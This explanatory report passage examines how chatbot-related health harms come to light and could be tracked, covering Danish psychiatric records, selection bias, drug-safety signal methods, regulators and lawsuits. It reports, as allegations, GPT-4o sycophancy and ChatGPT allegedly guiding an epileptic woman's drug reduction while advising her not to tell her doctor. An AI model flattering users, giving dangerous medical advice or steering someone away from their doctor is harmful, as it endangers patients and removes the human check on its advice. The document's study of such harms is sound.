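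News reports left out some of this uncertainty. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* states as fact that the chatbot suggested swapping sodium chloride for sodium bromide. It also says the doctors asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from the diet, but the question in the doctors' own report doesn't mention food. OpenAI didn't clear the matter up. When a reporter asked about the case for Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, which state that its services are not for diagnosing or treating illness.

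OpenAI may have had the man's conversation, but it couldn't have learned his bromide level from it. Without that level, a few lines about chloride would hardly have stood out among millions of other chats.

### What Danish clinicians wrote down

Single cases can't show how often professionals see such harm. For *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients*, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the records of the whole psychiatric service in the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million inhabitants. Between September 2022 and June 2025, 53,974 patients had at least one contact with the service, and staff wrote 10.7 million notes about them.

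The researchers searched the notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 likely misspellings that ChatGPT suggested. They found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two of them read each note independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

They judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of these patients. Delusions were the main problem in 11 cases, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six and eating disorders in five. Mania, compulsions, depression, anxiety and several other problems each accounted for fewer than five. Some patients had used a chatbot to count calories or to look up methods of suicide.

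Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive for their mental health, such as learning about their illness, talking through problems or easing loneliness. Twenty had used them for practical tasks. The three numbers don't show how harm compares with benefit among all patients, because staff have more reason to write about a chatbot when something has gone wrong.

Staff mentioned a chatbot in the notes of only 0.23% of patients in the Danish records. More than a third of British adults in an October 2025 survey had used one to support their mental health, according to Shah and Morrin. The countries and periods differ, and the Danish records begin shortly before ChatGPT was released, but the gap is so wide that staff must have missed or left out most of their patients' chatbot use. They had no routine question about it, and the search would also have missed notes that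 mentioned only Gemini or Claude.

In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard says there are many more cases than the 38 identified. The number of notes rose over time, which he attributes partly to staff becoming more aware of chatbots. He also thinks enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. The study can't establish that risk, because nobody knows how these patients would have fared without a chatbot, though the warning may still be sensible advice for a doctor to give.

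The 38 patients make up 0.07% of the 53,974, the same percentage as in OpenAI's estimate. This is a coincidence, because the two figures measure different things.

| | OpenAI's estimate | Danish records |
|---|---|---|
| Who was counted | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | Possible harm of any kind from a chatbot |
| Out of whom | ChatGPT users active in a given week | Psychiatric patients, whether or not they used a chatbot |
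| Period | One week | Two years and nine months |
| Source | Users' conversations | Clinicians' notes |

OpenAI's figure includes users with mania even if ChatGPT gave them excellent advice and they followed it, but the Danish count of 38 includes a patient with mania only if a clinician wrote something suggesting that a chatbot had made the illness worse. The figures also cover different periods. Over nearly three years rather than one week, OpenAI's share would be much higher if different people showed signs of psychosis or mania each week, but it would hardly change if they were mostly the same people.

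The figures also no longer match if the Danish one includes only delusions and mania, which leaves 12 to 15 patients, or 0.02% to 0.03%. The Vanderbilt records are a better comparison because they also come from clinicians. At Vanderbilt, 0.013% of patients had psychosis linked to chatbot use, while in Denmark 0.020% had delusions as the main problem. Both figures would rise if more clinicians asked patients about chatbots and recorded the answers, even if no more patients became ill.

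## How far can professionals' reports be trusted, and how could they be collected?

Professionals' reports can show that a kind of chatbot failure happens, but not how often, mainly because the chatbot's answer affects who makes an appointment. Drug regulators have worked with similar reports for decades, though their methods only partly suit chatbots. Official channels for reporting harm mostly cover medical devices, and regulators don't generally treat ordinary chatbots as medical devices.

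### Alarming errors and reassuring errors

Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot about a symptom, and 5% of them get a wrong answer and believe it. The other 9,500 get a correct answer, and 10% of them book a visit to a doctor. Perhaps 40% of the misled people will book if the wrong answers are alarming, such as a harmless mole described as probable cancer, but perhaps only 2% will if the answers are reassuring.

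| | Wrong answers alarm | Wrong answers reassure |
|---|---|---|
| People misled | 500 | 500 |
| Misled people who book a visit | 200 | 10 |
| Other people who book a visit | 950 | 950 |
| Share of visitors with a wrong belief | 17% | 1% |

The chatbot is wrong equally often in both cases. A doctor who judged it by these patients would think it was wrong more than three times as often as it is in the first case, and would hardly notice a problem in the second. This is selection bias, which occurs when the observed cases differ systematically from the unobserved ones.

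Real chatbots make both kinds of error. If half of the 500 wrong answers were alarming and half reassuring, 100 alarmed people and five reassured ones would book. Doctors would find that 95% of their misled patients had worried needlessly, and might conclude that chatbots mainly exaggerate. They could correct for this if they knew how much more likely alarmed people are to book, but they can't learn that from the patients they see.

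*How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) quotes Andrew Elnazir, a dentist who sees patients already worried about needing a lot of dental work because of what a chatbot said about a photo of their teeth. The chatbot may have mistaken a stain for a cavity. If it makes the opposite mistake, the person has no reason to book an appointment, so Elnazir is unlikely to see them until the tooth hurts.

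Lawyers have the same problem. The woman with nine legal grounds against her landlord came to a legal clinic, but a tenant would probably have stayed at home if a chatbot had wrongly told her that she had no claim. Teachers are less affected because students come to class whatever a chatbot has told them.

### From the consulting room to the record

Many cases that do reach a professional are never reported. Suppose that half of the patients in the first column mention the chatbot, which may be optimistic because many conceal it. Suppose also that doctors recognise 70% of the false beliefs they hear about and write down 20% of those. Doctors would then write 14 notes about the 200 misled patients, out of 500 people whom the chatbot misled.

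Doctors also make mistakes. If they wrongly reject 3% of the correct beliefs that patients mention, and record these cases as often as they record real chatbot errors, they will write roughly three notes that blame the chatbot for their own mistakes. Three mistaken notes out of 17 may be tolerable. But when the chatbot's wrong answers reassure patients, the ten misled patients lead to less than one note on average, so most of the notes would be mistaken. A useful report therefore includes the test result or document that settled the question, so that somebody else can check it.

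A rise in reports is also hard to interpret. If staff started to record 40% of cases instead of 20%, the number of recorded cases would double without any change in the chatbot. Growing awareness probably explains part of the rise in the Danish psychiatric records. Drug safety researchers face the same problem. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents*, a German study, lists media attention, new legal requirements and the newness of a drug among the factors that can change the number of reports, and concludes that their effects can't be separated. According to *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, reports to the European database increased after new rules took effect in 2012, apparently mainly because patients and relatives reported more non-serious reactions.

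### What drug regulators learn from reports

Regulators collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and companies, but most side effects are never reported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had searched intensively for side effects and then checked how many the regulator knew about. In the median study, 94% went unreported. Even in studies of particular serious reactions, the median was 85%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes of a life-threatening skin reaction, of which doctors and others had reported only 4%.

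Regulators can't estimate the total number of reactions by multiplying the reports by a fixed number, because the unreported share ranged from 82% to 98% in the middle half of the studies. Ten reports could therefore represent anywhere from about 56 to 500 reactions.

They can, however, compare drugs with each other. In *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) described a simple method they developed with Britain's Yellow Card database, the proportional reporting ratio. It compares the share of a drug's reports that concern one reaction with the same share for other drugs. The numbers below are invented.

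| | Reports of liver injury | Reports of other reactions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| All other drugs | 400 | 19,600 | 20,000 |

Liver injury makes up 10% of the reports about drug X and 2% of those about other drugs, so the ratio is 5. Evans and colleagues counted a result as a signal if it had at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared of at least 4 on a statistical test, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. Drug X easily meets these criteria, with a chi-squared of about 62.

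The method doesn't require anyone to know how many people took the drug. If doctors report only 6% of the cases of each reaction, all four numbers shrink by the same factor and the ratio is still 5. But if a news story doubles the liver reports for drug X alone, the ratio rises to about 9 even though the number of people injured hasn't changed.

Evans and colleagues tried the method on 15 newly marketed drugs and found 481 signals. Seventy percent were known side effects, 13% probably came from the disease being treated, and 17% needed further investigation. Reports about chatbots could also confuse cause and effect, since heavy chatbot use can be a symptom of an illness rather than its cause.

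A signal is only a reason to investigate. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains in *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* that it lists a drug when it is evaluating a possible risk, not when it has found that the drug causes the harm. It may later change the label, ask for more data or conclude that there is no link. *Disproportionality Analysis of the Five Most Widespread Neurological Effects of COVID-19 Vaccines* likewise cautions that research using disproportionality ratios can neither estimate a real risk nor prove a cause. For example, IntuitionLabs' *FAERS 2026* (2026) describes a warning about suicidal thoughts in people who take GLP-1 drugs, which are used for diabetes and weight loss. The warning began in July 2023, and regulators reversed it after an analysis of 91 trials.

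### Why chatbots are harder to monitor than drugs

Unlike tablets from the same packet, a chatbot can differ from one chat to the next. Its developer can change the model, the hidden instructions or the chatbot's memory of earlier chats without the doctor noticing, and the worst version of GPT-4o's sycophancy lasted only days. A report that mentions only "ChatGPT" could describe any of dozens of products, so reports need to include at least the date, and preferably the model's name.

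There is also no standard amount of chatbot use. One person asks a single question, while another returns to the subject for months. Because each message influences the next answer, two patients who used the same model on the same day may have read entirely different advice.

Most importantly, only the chatbot's developer can count how many users asked about a topic, such as stopping an epilepsy drug, in a given month. Drug safety reports also don't show how many people use a drug, but researchers can sometimes estimate this from other sources, as the German study did by comparing reports with prescriptions that insurers had paid for. OpenAI has published estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis or suicidal planning, so regular counts for common medical topics seem feasible.

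Researchers could calculate a proportional reporting ratio for chatbots without those counts if one database collected reports on several products. They could check, for example, whether advice to stop a medicine makes up a larger share of reports for one chatbot than for others. The result would be hard to interpret because a chatbot with a dedicated health service will attract more questions about medicines.

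### Where a professional can report a chatbot now

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, compares it with HumanLine, a smaller but more carefully edited collection, and finds that coverage is very uneven because most people have never heard of either. Entries are often copies of news stories. For example, the database's report on invented references in Michigan is WKAR's article about the librarians, so their observations were included only after a journalist had written about them.

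Evidence can also look stronger than it is when others repeat it. The OECD runs a monitor that gathers news articles about AI incidents and uses AI to summarise them. *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients*, an entry in that monitor, summarises the Danish records study and states that chatbot use "directly led to" worse mental health. The researchers had found only possible harm in clinicians' notes.

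Medical regulators have more experience collecting reports, but they mostly deal with products that count as medical devices. In the United States, whether a product counts depends on whether its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. OpenAI states that ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), written by two Harvard students and published by the Petrie-Flom Center, argues that the FDA should look beyond this disclaimer because the law lets it consider how customers use a product. The FDA has so far left such chatbots unregulated.

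The FDA's new Adverse Event Monitoring System therefore doesn't solve the problem. It replaced the main database for drug reports on 11 March 2026, and the FDA planned to add device reports in May. But Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes that the launch did not change what companies must submit. Steptoe's *The FDA cleared its first patient facing LLM* describes the first app cleared by the agency in which a language model talks to patients. A fixed algorithm calculates the drug dose, and the model only handles the conversation. The FDA has authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, but none for mental health, although many people use general chatbots for that purpose.

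The FDA is reconsidering its approach. Singh, Vecchione and colleagues (2025), in *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, told the agency that people's everyday use of chatbots complicates both the idea of intended use and the monitoring of products after release. In a discussion paper described in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the FDA considers evaluating generative AI somewhat as medical schools and licensing boards evaluate doctors. It cites proposals that include periodic re-evaluation and public reporting, but these would still apply only to devices.

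In Britain, the Yellow Card scheme has a form for software and AI. According to Pulse's *MHRA asks GPs to report all AI inaccuracies to Yellow Card scheme*, incidents can be reported when a device's output leads someone to "not seek additional medical advice", which includes errors that falsely reassure. However, the scheme is for medical devices, and the MHRA, the regulator that runs it, tells health services that reporting is good practice rather than a legal duty.

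Few people use the form even for AI tools in their own surgeries. HSJ (2026), a British health service journal, found that the scheme had received five reports in a year about voice tools that write up consultations, which many family doctors use. Only three of the 23 registered suppliers were listed on the reporting website until HSJ asked about the others, and the regulator then added them all. A consultant blamed the low number of reports on low awareness and the effort involved. If doctors don't report errors in software they use every day, they are unlikely to report a chatbot they have never seen.

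Reiter slightly overstates the case in writing that governments do not require anyone to report chatbot incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health. California requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents", but these are events such as losing control of a model or a catastrophe with many deaths, so one patient's missed diagnosis would not normally qualify. In both places, developers seldom learn that a user became ill, and a doctor who does learn of it has no corresponding duty to tell them.

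Developers' feedback buttons have a similar weakness. They appear inside the conversation, so only the patient can press them. By the time a blood test has shown that the answer was wrong, the patient may have no reason to go back and rate it. The patient and doctor could rate it together during the appointment if the patient still has the conversation.

### What two families of evidence reach the courts

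Lawsuits can document both a chatbot conversation and a medical outcome. No court has made a finding in either of the cases below, so the accounts here are the plaintiffs' allegations.

Scott Winters, the Florida pastor, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in July 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* reports that he spent months asking ChatGPT about worsening symptoms. When he mentioned tenderness in his groin, ChatGPT allegedly called it "not something dangerous" and later urged him to keep resting in a recliner. On 13 July 2025 he had a massive pulmonary embolism (blood clots blocking the lung's arteries). OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that it is too simple to blame chatbots alone for people's medical decisions.

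One of the doctors who treated Winters allegedly blamed ChatGPT's advice. According to FindLaw, the doctor said that lying in the recliner had caused the embolism, while The Next Web reports that doctors thought immobility had probably made it worse. Winters also says that ChatGPT attributed six weeks of embolism symptoms to something else. ChatGPT may have missed existing clots, given advice that helped clots form in the recliner, or both, and a developer would need different tests to find each failure.

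The parents of Bowen Wan, a Seattle woman with epilepsy, sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026) reports that Wan, who had problems with memory and speech and was about to lose her job, asked ChatGPT for help reducing lamotrigine, her anti-seizure medicine. ChatGPT allegedly drew up a schedule of about 25 days, later sped it up, and called her symptoms part of recovery when she had seizures. She died on 12 February, and the medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

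Logs showed that Wan had raised concerns about the reduction at least 158 times. ChatGPT only occasionally told her to talk to doctors, and at one point it allegedly advised her not to tell her doctor about the plan. If so, besides giving dangerous advice, the chatbot discouraged her from consulting the person most likely to notice it. People with epilepsy who take their medicine can also die suddenly, so the logs alone can't prove that the reduction killed her.

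Unlike incident databases, courts can order companies to hand over records and can hear doctors under oath. But lawsuits take years and often end in private settlements. They also concern the worst outcomes, and only those where someone found the conversation and a lawyer thought the case worth bringing. A patient who lost two weeks to a wrong diagnosis and then recovered will hardly ever sue.

### Better ways to collect observations

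The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard wants clinicians to publish case reports, with their patients' consent, so that research no longer depends on press stories. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he also calls for patient interviews and for experiments that measure volunteers' thoughts, mood and brain activity while they use a chatbot. Case reports would describe delusions more reliably than newspapers do, but clinicians would still choose which cases to write up.

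An open question to a whole profession can reveal failures that nobody thought to ask about. Kim and colleagues' survey of Korean psychiatrists used such a question, and two people coded the answers independently. They also recorded how close each psychiatrist had been to the event, which helps separate what doctors saw from what they had heard. Any reporting form should include a question about this, since several accountants or doctors may otherwise report the same story.

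To count errors, clinics would have to ask every patient at intake, through a receptionist or on a form, whether they had consulted a chatbot about this problem and what it said, even if the doctor doesn't suspect they used one. The doctor would add the final diagnosis later. Asking everyone removes most of the effect of staff awareness and gives the clinic a denominator, but it requires many patients. If ten out of 1,000 patients had a wrong belief from a chatbot, the true share could plausibly lie between 0.5% and 1.8%.

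A network of sentinel practices could measure how often patients arrive with beliefs they formed with a chatbot. Sentinel practices are a fixed group of clinics that carefully record every case of something so that its frequency in a larger population can be estimated, as some countries do for influenza. If 50 practices each saw 100 patients a day and asked all of them about chatbots on one day a month, they would cover 60,000 patients a year. At one minute per patient, each practice would spend 100 minutes a month, which is realistic if someone pays for the time.

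Neither design reaches people who stay at home. One solution is to select patients by illness rather than by belief. Nearly everyone who survives a large pulmonary embolism reaches a hospital, whatever a chatbot told them. A hospital could ask all such patients when their symptoms began, what they consulted and when they first sought care, then compare delays between patients who used a chatbot and those who didn't. People who ask chatbots may be more reluctant to see doctors anyway, so a longer delay wouldn't prove that the chatbot caused it. The dates and wording of the conversations would help to show whether the reluctance came before the chatbot's advice.

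Chatbot developers could also survey users who never saw a doctor. A company could invite a random sample of people who had asked about a symptom to answer a few questions a month later, including whether they saw a doctor and what the doctor found. Many would ignore the invitation, and the survey would miss anyone who had died, but this is the only design here that samples from all users instead of only those who became patients.

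Patients can also donate transcripts, so that researchers have both the conversation and the outcome. Donors might choose which conversations to share, as they did in the JUSTICE study, so researchers should ask for every conversation about the illness between two dates.

If researchers have the transcript and the right model version, they can replay the patient's messages many times and count how often the chatbot repeats the bad answer. The doctors in the bromide case had neither. The replay also has to include anything the chatbot had stored from other chats. If 100 replays produce no dangerous answer, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, or 30,000 dangerous answers if a million people asked.

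This works only while the model still exists. When the parents of a 19-year-old sued over his fatal overdose, OpenAI said the conversations took place on a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, according to Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026). Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* identifies the model as GPT-4o. If an illness takes a year to appear, the model that contributed to it will usually have been withdrawn by then, but developers could let approved researchers keep running models that are no longer public.

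### Privacy and workload

All of these designs require patients to give up some privacy. A chatbot conversation about a rash may also mention an affair, a debt or the illness of a friend who hasn't agreed to share it. A note in the medical record stays there for years, and a lawyer or insurer may read it. Patients who know this may conceal their chatbot use even more often, which would damage both the data and their care.

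For most purposes, a report needs only the product, the date, the belief in one sentence and the evidence against it. An anonymous form could collect this outside the medical record. But nobody could then remove duplicates or find out how the patient fared later, so a few sentinel practices that report with full consent would also be useful.

Workload may be the bigger obstacle. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, cite their earlier finding that professionals' knowledge and attitudes are strongly related to under-reporting, which suggests that training would help. But training won't give a doctor with 50 patients in a morning time to fill in a form. The doctor could tick a box during the consultation and leave the details to someone else.

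Lawyers have to be more careful than doctors, because sharing a client's conversation could expose it to the other side. They could still report the type of error without describing the case, for example that a chatbot mixed the divorce rules of Virginia and Texas. Accountants could do the same with a wrong VAT deadline.

Librarians could most easily start collecting reports, because an invented reference is easy to check and usually contains nothing private. A shared list would save each library from searching for the same nonexistent article, and developers could test new models against it. But the list should not be open to every web crawler, or the invented titles may end up in the training data of future chatbots.
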